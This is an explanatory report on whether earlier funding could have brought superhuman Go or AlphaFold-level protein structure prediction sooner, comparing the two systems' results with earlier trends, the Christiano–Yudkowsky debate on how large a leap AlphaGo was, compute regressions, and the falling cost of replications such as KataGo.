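# Could earlier sustained investment have produced superhuman Go or protein structure prediction years sooner?

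## The two breakthroughs and what "years sooner" means

AlphaGo and AlphaFold are AI systems from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. AlphaGo plays the board game Go and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020, its second version matched the accuracy of laboratory experiments for most proteins in a blind test.

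Both problems were decades old, and progress on both had been slow. Then a well-funded team took up each one, and the field advanced a long way within a few years. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis still describes AlphaGo's win as coming "a decade before many experts thought possible" (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*). This history fits two explanations. Perhaps a lack of money had been holding progress back, and a patron in 2005 could have produced the same results much sooner. Or perhaps cheap chips, large databases and a handful of ideas became available shortly before DeepMind started work, and the same money would have achieved little in 2005.

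### What happened

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A group of stones comes off the board when no empty point is left next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

AlphaGo played its first formal match on 5–9 October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion, and won 5–0. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that no program had previously beaten a professional on the full board in an even game. Fan Hui did win two of the five informal games they also played at a faster pace. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It learned without any human games and won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

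Researchers test their methods for predicting protein structures at CASP, which takes place every two years. Its organisers collect structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, give out only the sequences, and compare each group's predictions with the solved structures. AlphaFold entered CASP13 in 2018 and finished first. For CASP14 in 2020, the team entered what Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call a completely different model. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

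### How AlphaGo picks a move

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10^360 possible games. The same calculation for chess, with about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, gives about 10^124. No computer can search every possible Go game, so a program has to consider fewer moves and stop searching before the game ends. AlphaGo uses a separate neural network for each of these tasks.

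The policy network suggests moves by processing the board as if it were an image and giving every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it on nearly 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server, until it correctly predicted the human's move 57% of the time. Then they had it play earlier copies of itself, a method called self-play, and adjusted it towards the moves that led to wins. The adjusted network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

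The value network estimates who will win from a given board position. It was harder to train. When the team used the human games, the network memorised their outcomes, and its error was about twice as high on new positions as on those it had trained on. The team then generated more than 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, after which the two errors nearly matched. These positions didn't exist in any database until DeepMind generated them, so in Go, computing power could produce training data.

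Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) ties the networks together. It builds a tree of possible continuations by running the same loop many times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest value of Q + u, and repeat until reaching a position at the edge of the tree. Q is the average result of that move so far. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
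2. Once the search has reached such a position often enough, add it to the tree and store the policy network's probabilities for the moves that follow.
3. Score the position. AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played to the end with a much cruder move-picker.
4. Pass the score back up the path and update Q and N for every move along it.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Early in the search, the bonus mostly determines which moves it explores. A move with P = 0.40 starts with four times the bonus of a move with P = 0.10, but after three visits its bonus has fallen to the same level. After that, AlphaGo keeps exploring the move only if its results are good.

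Each part made the program stronger. The full program on one machine had an Elo rating of 2,890 (the next section explains the scale). The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without rollouts, and 2,077 with a simpler move-picker in place of the policy network.

AlphaGo Zero is simpler. It uses one network to suggest moves and judge positions, and it has no rollouts. It starts from random play and improves because a search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The team trained the network to imitate the search and predict the winner, ran new searches with the improved network, and repeated. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit this change of algorithm with most of the gain in strength and efficiency.

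From here on, this report distinguishes training compute, the arithmetic done once to build the system, from playing compute, the arithmetic done to choose each move. For the first AlphaGo, the listed training runs took about four weeks on 50 GPUs (graphics chips well suited to neural networks). Playing the match against Fan Hui took 176 GPUs and 1,202 ordinary processors.

### Measuring strength in Go

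The Elo scale converts a difference in ratings into a predicted result. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected share of games that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 230 points therefore means winning 79% of the time, and a lead of 800 means 99%.

Human Go players hold kyu grades as beginners and dan grades as strong amateurs. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9, on which Fan Hui held 2 dan and Lee Sedol 9 dan. One amateur dan is worth roughly 230 Elo points. When players are unequal, the weaker one can take handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. In DeepMind's tournament, four handicap stones raised the Elo rating of Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, from 1,929 to 2,526. AlphaGo on a single machine still won 77% of those games. The ratings implied a win rate of 89%, so large gaps on this scale are approximate.

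Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, later rated every version of AlphaGo in one tournament at five seconds a move. (TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.)

| Version | Notable result | Elo | Chips for neural networks during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
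| AlphaGo Master | top professionals online, 60–0, by January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days of training) | AlphaGo Master, 89–11, 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

In Go, "superhuman" means that a program reliably beats the best living players in even games. The Fan Hui match does not meet that standard, since hundreds of professionals were stronger than he was. The Lee Sedol match is the usual date, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a program exactly as good as Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. Winning sixty out of sixty games against top professionals settles the matter. Superhuman Go therefore dates to March 2016 by convention and January 2017 on a strict reading, and the ten-month difference matters little when the dispute is about a decade.

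### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists have done it for around 100,000 distinct proteins, but they know the amino acid sequences of billions.

AlphaFold relies mainly on evidence from evolution. It searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences, position by position, in a table called a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one may ruin the fit unless the other changes too, so over millions of years their columns in the table tend to change together. Columns that change together are therefore a hint that those parts of the chain are close in space.

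AlphaFold 2 keeps the MSA alongside a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. A stack of 48 network blocks passes information back and forth between the two. The pair table has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions, so if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. Jumper and colleagues built that constraint into the network by having it update each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair. A final module gives every amino acid a position and an orientation. The amino acids all start at the same point and move out into a structure. This structure goes back through the network several times for refinement. The output is a set of coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen. The 2018 system used an earlier design, in which a network predicted distances between positions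 and a separate procedure then built the shape from them.

The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures. As with Go, the team also generated some of its own data. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 further sequences, and the final version trained on both those predictions and the PDB structures. The main training run took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores.

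### Why "superhuman" is the wrong word for proteins

Nobody can work out where a protein's atoms go by reading a sequence of 300 amino acids. There is therefore no human champion to beat, and researchers judge predictions against structures determined by experiment.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. In the hardest category, proteins with no similar known structure, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87.0, according to DeepMind (2020). Experimental structures also contain errors, so a perfect 100 is not a sensible target.

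Any claim about "years sooner" depends on which level of accuracy counts. Jumper and colleagues claim accuracy competitive with experiment in a majority of cases, a level reached in 2020. A lower level would have been reached earlier, and the earliest feasible date for it would probably be earlier too.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape. Hassabis and many others call the problem it solved "the protein folding problem", but structure prediction is strictly one component of that problem. Another is the physics of folding, which concerns how the chain reaches its final shape, including which forces push it and in what order. Researchers study this by simulating the molecule's motion, but the computation becomes overwhelming even for proteins of moderate size.

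AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. While refining a structure, it moves each amino acid independently, even if this breaks the chain. For one large CASP14 protein, the intermediate shapes included long strings that no real molecule would form. The team runs a standard physical force field at the end, but this corrects the bond geometry without making the prediction more accurate. Funding for "protein folding" in 2000 could well have paid for faster simulation, which is different from what AlphaFold does.

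### The latest of three dates

A system like these needs affordable computing power, enough data and the right ideas. Looking back, one can try to put a date on each. The earliest feasible date is the last of the three to arrive:

earliest feasible date = the latest of (compute date at a given budget, data date, ideas date)

deferred progress = actual date − earliest feasible date

Deferred progress is progress that money could have delivered but didn't, because nobody paid for it. The definition has to include a budget, because computing gets cheaper every year and a richer sponsor can afford the necessary compute sooner.

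In an invented example, a program appears in 2018 that reads medieval handwriting as well as trained scholars do. The computing it needs would have cost $80 million in 2004, and the price halved every two years, so a sponsor with $10 million could have afforded it in 2010. Libraries had scanned enough manuscripts by 2011. The last technique it depends on appeared in 2013, so that is the earliest feasible date, and deferred progress is five years.

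A sponsor with $40 million reaches the compute date in 2006, but the earliest possible date for the capability is still 2013, because the necessary technique did not exist before then. A sponsor with $2.5 million has to wait until 2014 for cheaper chips, and deferred progress shrinks to four years. With the $10 million budget, the years from 2010 to 2013 are a hardware overhang, a period when computers could already support the capability but the software did not yet exist.

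The formula leaves out the time needed to hire people and get the system working. That can easily take two years after every ingredient is available, so a result of one or two years is very weak evidence that funders neglected the problem.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a rough version of this argument in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* the day before the Lee Sedol match. He wanted people to adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how surprising AlphaGo was. DeepMind's tests showed the program's rating rising from around 2,200 to well over 3,000 as it used more chips during play. He concluded that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman player 10 or 20 years earlier, and that the project had perhaps only just become worth attempting. He did not estimate the cost of an earlier attempt, and his evidence was about the compute used during play.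 Even if he is right about 1996 and 2006, a superhuman player might still have been possible between 2007 and 2014.

### Sending back the method, or only the money

In the hindsight counterfactual, people in the past get the finished recipe (the full set of methods, data and settings that produces a system of a given strength) and need only the means to run it. The date when the ideas became available no longer limits how early the system could arrive. For the handwriting program, the remaining dates are 2010 and 2011, and the later one sets the limit, so the program could have arrived seven years early instead of five. If the sponsor could also have paid to scan manuscripts sooner, it could have arrived eight years early.

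In the money-only counterfactual, researchers get more funding but still have to find the method themselves. This is much closer to what "earlier sustained investment" would have meant in practice.

The hindsight case gives an upper bound on how many years sooner money alone could have produced the result. People with the money and the recipe can do anything that people with only the money can do, including ignoring the recipe, so they cannot finish later. This holds only if both groups have the same budget and the same freedom to spend it on collecting data. If a cheaper recipe exists that nobody has found, the true limit is earlier.

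The two cases can be far apart, as the cost of rebuilding AlphaGo today shows. In *Eric Jang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh interviewed Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who had been rebuilding it on a sabbatical. Jang estimated that work which once took DeepMind a team of scientists and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Cheaper hardware and AI coding tools explain part of the drop. But Jang also knew from the start that the approach works, and could build on a decade of other people's improvements to it. DeepMind's team in 2014 had neither advantage, and a team in 2005 would have had even less to go on.

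The money-only case has no simple formula, because money changes the three dates themselves. It pays for data, such as scanned manuscripts, more protein structures solved in the laboratory or millions of games of self-play. It also pays for ideas, through salaries and experiments that fail. But some ideas come from other fields. AlphaGo's networks used a design that had already worked well in image recognition, and someone funding computer Go would have had no particular reason to fund research on recognising photographs.

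The date for the handwriting program depends on where its last technique came from. If it came from expensive trial and error on manuscripts, a sponsor who started in 2005 might have found it by 2009 and had a working program in 2010, three years earlier than the three-date answer. If it came from an unrelated field, the sponsor would have waited until 2013 like everyone else. A sponsor who backed the wrong approach could have spent the whole $10 million and still had no working program in 2018.

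## How far ahead of the earlier trends the results were

If Go programs would have beaten the best humans around 2016 anyway, DeepMind's investment did little to change the date. Estimates of how far DeepMind was ahead of the earlier trend in Go range from roughly zero to ten years, depending mostly on the unit of measurement. In protein structure prediction, scores had been flat for so long that there is almost no earlier trend to use for comparison.

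### A stone a year

The usual baseline for Go comes from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She collected the records she could find of how well programs played and estimated that they improved by about one stone (one handicap stone or one amateur grade) a year over three decades.

The records of Go programs' progress are patchy. For the 1980s, Grace had little more than the guesses of people in the field. Until 2000, the winner of an annual tournament for programs could play for prize money against teenage trainees, who gave it a large head start. The smallest head start with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and didn't change over another three years. The data improve once programs start earning ratings against people on the KGS internet server, where the leading program, Zen, gained close to one grade a year.

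Nick Wedd, who compiled the human–computer games behind computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, lists further problems. The programs ran on anything from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors, and the humans' grades come from rating systems that disagree. One of his data points allows a rough check on the slope. At the end of 1997 the best program, Handtalk, received an 11-stone handicap against three strong trainees and won two of the three games, which puts it near 6 kyu. The best programs of 2012 were at about 5 dan. That is a gain of ten grades in a little over 14 years, or about 0.7 a year.

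In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years. Brundage notes that the forecast was one year off. This accuracy was partly luck, since the programs' best ranks on KGS rose more slowly over the next few years, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have adjusted his calculation if he had repeated it in early 2015. The forecast also assumed that the programs themselves would keep improving. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, assumed no further improvement in the search method and estimated 32 years.

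Grace estimated that better hardware accounted for about half of the yearly improvement. Doubling a program's computation added roughly 100 Elo points, enough to beat the same program with half the computation about 65% of the time, and each further doubling added a little less. A sponsor who only bought a hundred times more hardware, which is between six and seven doublings, would therefore have gained at most about 660 points, or three years of improvement at the trend rate.

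The other half came from better software, which very few people were writing. Most of the leading programs had one or two developers, and university groups wrote the rest.

### Sixteen years of progress in five

In September 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued about whether AI advances gradually or in leaps. Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo as one example of a leap. In the transcript that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Christiano tries to work out how big a leap it was.

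Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones. The best programs had reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. About four years later, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger, and he attributed one of those stones to the extra hardware it used during play. That put DeepMind roughly on the trend. Its best version then gained about 8 more stones, which left it 7 to 10 stones ahead. Christiano attributed about 3 of these to computing power and estimated that the rest equaled six years of progress at the earlier rate. He suspected that DeepMind's rating method overstated the lead, so he settled on about five years.

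Then he redid the sum in Elo points, taking 200 a year as the earlier rate of progress. He put DeepMind's best system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. (He called it AlphaZero, but the figure comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper of 2017.)

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used during play, and a little more because a program trained against itself tends to get an inflated rating at the top of the scale. That left 7 to 9 years. In a later edit, he said his best guess, all things considered, was probably 10, which was "just a lot bigger than 5".

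DeepMind's published ratings support the gap of 3,200 Elo points, with AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and Crazy Stone at 1,929, a difference of 3,256. The earlier rate of progress is less certain. If programs gained 0.7 stones a year and each stone is worth 230 Elo points, the rate was about 160 points a year. The gap then represents 20 years of progress, and the lead before deductions is 15 years instead of 11.

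Christiano's ten-year figure compares DeepMind's results with what a handful of hobbyists and academics would have produced if they had carried on as before, perhaps reaching AlphaGo Zero's level in 2027. It does not show that the same results were possible ten years earlier, because DeepMind's work between 2014 and 2017 may have relied on chips and methods that nobody had in 2007. It does suggest that progress could be faster than the old rate under the conditions of those three years.

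The lead is also much smaller when measured by when a program first beat the best human. On Wedd's conversion, a top professional is equivalent to a 9-dan amateur. A program at 4 or 5 dan in 2012 that gained a stone a year would have reached that level in 2016 or 2017, so the Lee Sedol match came on time or a year early. The lead is larger in Elo. Brundage put Lee at around 3,500, almost 1,600 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929. Closing that gap at 200 points a year would have taken eight years, so the match came about four years early.

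### Too little money, or a missing idea

Yudkowsky's first complaint was about this sensitivity to the unit. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. Elo is the obvious scale for playing strength, and he worried that someone had searched the record for a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable. Based on his own feel for the game, he called going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional "a HELL of a leap for 4 years". He also doubted whether the programs of 2012 deserved their 5-dan rank, since they might have earned it under narrow conditions such as fast games.

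Christiano answered that nobody had chosen the stone graph with hindsight, because it predated AlphaGo, and Grace did publish in 2013. He had also been using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points all along. But his estimate doubled when he did the calculation directly in Elo, so Yudkowsky's instinct about the size of the leap was good.

They disagreed more deeply about the cause. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's lead to "extremely little investment in playing better go". He argued that in a field where many people are spending heavily, someone will already have made most of the easy improvements, so a newcomer can add only a little. Few people had tried in Go, and AlphaGo took far more engineering effort than any earlier Go program, so it was no surprise that even an early prototype beat them all. He thought that new inventions usually start out small and not very useful, attract money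 as they improve, and then advance at a steadier pace. On this view, the one-stone-a-year trend reflected how little anyone was spending, and a serious budget could have steepened it.

He suggested chess as a comparison, because programmers had put much more work into it and its progress had been smoother. If neural networks produced only a small bump in chess, that would suggest the jump in Go was so large because Go had been neglected earlier. Christiano's ratings data ended with the first chess programs to evaluate positions with a neural network, and he admitted he didn't know how large the effect was.

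Yudkowsky thought that a new idea could achieve what no amount of spending on old ones could. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) summarises the argument with the example of the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly rather than a failed one with four times the wingspan. Having nearly all the pieces may be worth almost nothing until someone finds the missing one. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky said that 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism might not deliver even 10% of the impact.

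He also rejected the assumption that sensible investors will find a valuable opportunity early and so make progress gradual. Financial markets, which have far more participants than AI research and much lower barriers to entry, reacted late to the mortgage crisis and to Covid. If traders with money at stake can miss obvious signs, it is unremarkable that nobody paid for better Go programs. It also doesn't follow that someone who did pay would have known what to pay for.

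Both accounts could be partly true. Perhaps nobody had found the idea because so few people were paid to look. But the accounts differ on what more money alone would have achieved. If Christiano is right, a large team in 2005 would have made rapid progress with whatever methods it had or could develop, whereas on Yudkowsky's account it might have produced a somewhat better version of the programs that already existed.

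The history of Go programs before AlphaGo offers some support for Yudkowsky's view, at least for the early years. Wedd says that from about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead, but Go programs had no good way to use it. The method behind Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006 and made computing power useful again. Spending a fortune on hardware in 2003 would therefore have achieved very little, while the same money would have achieved more after 2006. Researchers ran a program called MoGo on supercomputers in 2008, but it got nowhere near the level of the best professionals.

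### Allowing for chips, data and people

Christiano's explanation depends on DeepMind's effort having been unusually large, and Brundage had gathered the relevant facts five years earlier. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, so the project was closer in scale to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue than to any other computer Go project. Facebook had one or two people working on its Go program, Darkforest.

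The hardware was just as lopsided. In DeepMind's main comparison with rival programs, AlphaGo ran on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, while Crazy Stone had slightly fewer processors and no GPUs. AlphaGo was rated around 2,200 with a single GPU, only a little above Crazy Stone and Zen. Running the same program on 280 GPUs and 1,920 processors raised its rating to over 3,000, which took it from strong amateur to professional level through hardware alone.

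Brundage also allowed for differences in training data. AlphaGo trained on human games from KGS, and he had not checked what comparable programs had used. He concluded that AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, but it was not obvious to him that AlphaGo was ahead at all after adjusting for the resources behind it.

This adjustment probably goes too far. Crazy Stone had no GPUs partly because it did not rely on large neural networks and so had little use for them. Giving its programmer 280 GPUs in 2013 would not have produced a professional-level player. DeepMind could improve its play at that rate by spending money only because it already had a program that could make good use of the hardware.

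AlphaGo Zero's results also weaken two of Brundage's three allowances, hardware during play and access to the KGS games. It was more than 1,400 Elo points stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, yet it used a twelfth as many chips during play and trained on no human games. Those two factors therefore cannot account for most of Christiano's ten years. The size of the team and the computing power used in training, which Brundage did not discuss, remain possible explanations.

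### Flat years in protein prediction

The records are better for protein structure prediction than for Go because independent assessors have scored every round of CASP. The relevant category is free modelling, CASP's hardest.

| CASP round | Best results in the hardest category (GDT_TS, approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | below 20 |
| about 2002 to 2012 | almost no change |
| 2014 | slight rise |
| 2016 | 40 |
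| 2018 | 58 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) |

The overall pattern in these figures is clear enough, though they aren't fully comparable. The targets change from round to round, and the last figure is a median while the 2016 and 2018 figures appear to be averages.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard, had entered his own method in the 2018 round. His essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), written just after the conference, described AlphaFold's advance as "two CASPs in one (really ~1.8x)". He extended the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016 to 2018. The second-placed group landed almost exactly on this trend line, while AlphaFold gained nearly twice as much as the trend predicted. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, by the blogger automatic-ally (2018), reports a rise from 40 points to about 58, which implies that a normal round adds about 10 points. Rounds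 are two years apart, so AlphaFold's first entry was not quite two years ahead of the trend.

AlQuraishi had good reason to tell readers to take the baseline "with a mountainful of salt", because it rests on two very unequal gains. Progress in 2014 was slight. In 2016, by his account, academic groups improved the score by about as much as DeepMind would two years later, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs CASP, reports a similar jump in the prediction of contacts, which are pairs of positions that lie close together in the folded protein. The best method's precision rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016, and 26 methods in 2016 did better than the best one of 2014. Structure prediction was therefore already improving quickly under ordinary academic funding when DeepMind arrived.

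GDT_TS measures how well a prediction gets the overall shape right. AlQuraishi found that AlphaFold's 2018 result was still far from a solution on a stricter version of the score.

AlQuraishi also had an explanation for the factor of two. One academic group had learned to predict distances between positions in a protein, while others predicted only whether the positions touched. Another group had a much better procedure for turning such predictions into a structure. The two groups were competing and kept their work largely secret, so nobody combined the advances, and without AlphaFold the field might not have combined them until 2020. AlQuraishi guessed that half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering. But he doubted that the team would have found its simple design without the people and computers to test so many possibilities quickly, since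 it had first tried and discarded much more complicated ones. This supports Christiano's view, because it means that money can help produce ideas as well as pay for hardware.

The leap in 2020 was larger. AlphaFold 2 reached an average score of about 85 in two years. AlQuraishi had thought this might take four if the trend continued with AlphaFold's result included, and he saw no particular reason to expect it to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs.

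One can repeat Christiano's calculation for proteins. If scores had risen by 10 points a round from 40 in 2016, they would have taken a little over nine years to reach 87, arriving in 2025. AlphaFold 2 was therefore about five years ahead. If the baseline is instead the flat decade before 2012, the old methods would never have reached 87, and the lead has no meaningful size. Five years is a reasonable estimate of the lead over the field's best recent rate of progress, but it depends heavily on the surge of 2016.

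### Progress per tenfold increase in computing

Trends over time combine everything that improved along the way. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to isolate one part of it. They gathered performance records in five fields, including Go and protein structure prediction, and looked up how much computing each system had used. Then they fitted a straight line of the form

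performance = a + b × log10(computing power)

so that b is the gain from ten times more computing.

| | Go | Proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 104 | 5 |
| Gain per tenfold increase in computing | 246 Elo points | 6.7 GDT_TS points |
| Share of variation that computing accounts for | 49% | 87% |

For Go, computing means the speed of the hardware during play, which had almost doubled every year since 1990. At face value, about half of the difference in strength between Go programs is associated with the hardware they ran on, and for protein programs nearly all of it is. If nothing else explained these associations, progress in both fields would have depended mostly on cheaper chips, and a sponsor could have brought the results about sooner by buying more of them.

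The protein result can't support that conclusion. Thompson and colleagues reviewed roughly 200 CASP papers, but almost none reported how much computing the method used, and they could extract figures for only five systems. They guessed that AlphaFold's first version used four times the computing of a smaller academic imitation, and acknowledge that this may miss much of its training. With five points, two of them AlphaFold systems, a line will fit well if the newest system used the most computing and scored highest.

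The Go sample is large enough to be informative, but individual programs typically lie about 400 Elo points from the trend line, which is two years of progress at Christiano's rate. It is also unclear how much playing strength a point represents. DeepMind put amateur grades 230 points apart, while Thompson and colleagues converted ranks to Elo using a European table that puts them about 100 apart, so their 246 points could be worth anything from one stone to two and a half.

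A more serious problem in both fields is that a regression on computing power can't separate its effect from the effects of whatever changed alongside it. AlphaGo had more chips than any earlier Go program, but also a larger team and a new kind of network. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they describe the effect as that of computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They still argue that computing power improves performance, because engineers in these fields see improvement when they add computing in experiments, and because the systems' owners would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. They also compared changes from one system to the next, to avoid mistaking two series that merely rise together for cause and effect. For Go, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power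 was still 209 points, but computing power accounted for only 24% of the variation in this comparison.

A cleaner way to test the effect of computing power is to vary it while keeping the method fixed. In Go, more computing power made programs stronger. AlphaGo's rating rose by more than 300 points for each tenfold increase in GPUs, and older programs gained about as much from an eightfold increase in computing power, at least while they were weak.

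For proteins, by contrast, Thompson and colleagues obtained results for Rosetta, a well-established academic program that generates many candidate structures for each protein, run with increasing amounts of computing. They report a gain of 3% per tenfold increase for the hardest targets, but the coefficient in their table is only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 GDT_TS points. Even if the 3% means 3 points, going from 40 to 87 would require almost sixteen tenfold increases. Rosetta already ran on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers, and adding every other computer in the world would have provided less than half of those increases.

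## How quickly later replications became cheaper

Rebuilding a system shows how much computing it needs more directly than a regression on old programs does. After DeepMind published its Go methods, other groups trained programs of similar strength, and one group used about a fiftieth of the computing that an earlier replication had needed. This drop suggests an argument that progress came later than it had to. If reaching the same strength needed 98% less computing so soon afterwards, the first run used far more than necessary, and a more efficient team could perhaps have trained such a program years before.

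### From thousands of chips to fewer than thirty

DeepMind's AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years (a TPU-year is one chip running for a year). Facebook then replicated the method as ELF OpenGo, and another replication, Leela Zero, ran on volunteers' computers. David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, trained his program KataGo in June 2019.

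| Program | Training hardware | Chip-years | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs, several days | 41 (TPU) | self-play only |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs, 13–14 days | 74 (V100) | self-play only |
| Leela Zero | volunteers' computers, several years | at least 10 times KataGo's computing | self-play, plus some of ELF's games |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs, 19 days | 1.4 (V100) | self-play only |

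KataGo ended up slightly stronger than ELF. It won 239 of 400 games when both programs ran 1,600 search steps per move, and a few more when they had equal thinking time on a single GPU.

TPU-years and GPU-years measure time on different chips, so ELF did not necessarily do more arithmetic than AlphaZero. To compare ELF, Leela Zero and KataGo fairly, Wu estimated how many positions each network evaluated during self-play and weighted every evaluation by the size of the network. A network with b blocks of layers and c channels (the features it tracks at each point on the board) costs roughly

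b × c² per evaluation

KataGo started with 6 blocks and 96 channels and finished with 20 blocks and 256 channels, so an early evaluation took about a twenty-fourth as much computing as a late one. With evaluations weighted this way, KataGo needed about 50 times less computing than ELF and 10 times less than Leela Zero. The Leela Zero figure is rough because bugs slowed the first part of Leela Zero's training, but Wu did not count the computing behind the games it took from ELF, and its final network was twice as deep as KataGo's. The comparison does not include AlphaZero.

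Reaching human professional level took even less compute. Wu also trained versions of KataGo to roughly that strength in about two days each, or 0.15 GPU-years on 27 GPUs.

### How KataGo saves computing

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learns by imitating its own searches and predicting who wins its own games. Most of Wu's changes let the network learn more from the same amount of self-play.

**Varied search length.** A game has only one winner, so it provides one result for learning to judge positions. Short searches are best for this because the program can finish more games. Learning to choose moves requires long searches, because a short search rarely departs from the network's first guess and the network learns little from it. KataGo initially ran 600 search steps on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225, and trained only on the positions with long searches.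 With the same amount of computing, it could play about 2.7 times as many games as a program that always ran 600 steps, and still run two-thirds as many long searches.

**Policy target pruning.** Self-play programs add random noise to their move choices so that they sometimes try unexpected moves. A good move can look bad at first, and the search may abandon it too early. KataGo therefore gives each move it tries a minimum number of search steps,

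minimum = √(2 × P × N)

where P is the move's probability after adding the noise and N is the total number of steps so far. A move with P = 0.03 gets at least 6 of the first 600 steps. Most of these moves really are bad, and a network that imitated the search exactly would learn to play them. Before training, KataGo subtracts the forced steps from every move except the most-visited one, unless the search would have chosen those steps anyway. The program can then explore widely without learning to play the bad moves it tried.

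KataGo uses **global pooling**. At several stages, it calculates the average and maximum of some features across the whole board and makes the results available at every point. AlphaGo's type of network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant fight has to pass through many layers. This matters a great deal in a ko, for example, where the players could capture and recapture the same stone forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before recapturing. The right move then depends on threats on the other side of the board.

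KataGo also predicts the opponent's reply, the final score and the final owner of each point. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Comparing predicted ownership with the final board shows which points it misjudged, so the network can learn to correct the error from fewer games.

KataGo also receives some Go knowledge that AlphaZero did not receive, such as whether a group can be captured in a ladder (a long forced sequence).

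Wu measured each component's contribution by retraining KataGo without it. The table shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Component removed | Training time | Earlier use of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | 1.37 times | none in this form |
| Forced steps and policy target pruning | 1.25 times | none in this form |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times | image recognition, 2018 |
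| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | Facebook's Darkforest, 2016 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times | the Go program CGI, 2018 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times | Go networks from 2015 onwards |

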